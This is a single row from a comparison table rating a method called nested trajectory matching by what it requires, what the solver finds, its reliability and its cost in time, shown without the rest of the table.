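| Nested trajectory matching | Known | Those the solver needs | Those the solver finds | Can be hesitant or incomplete | High, sometimes days |
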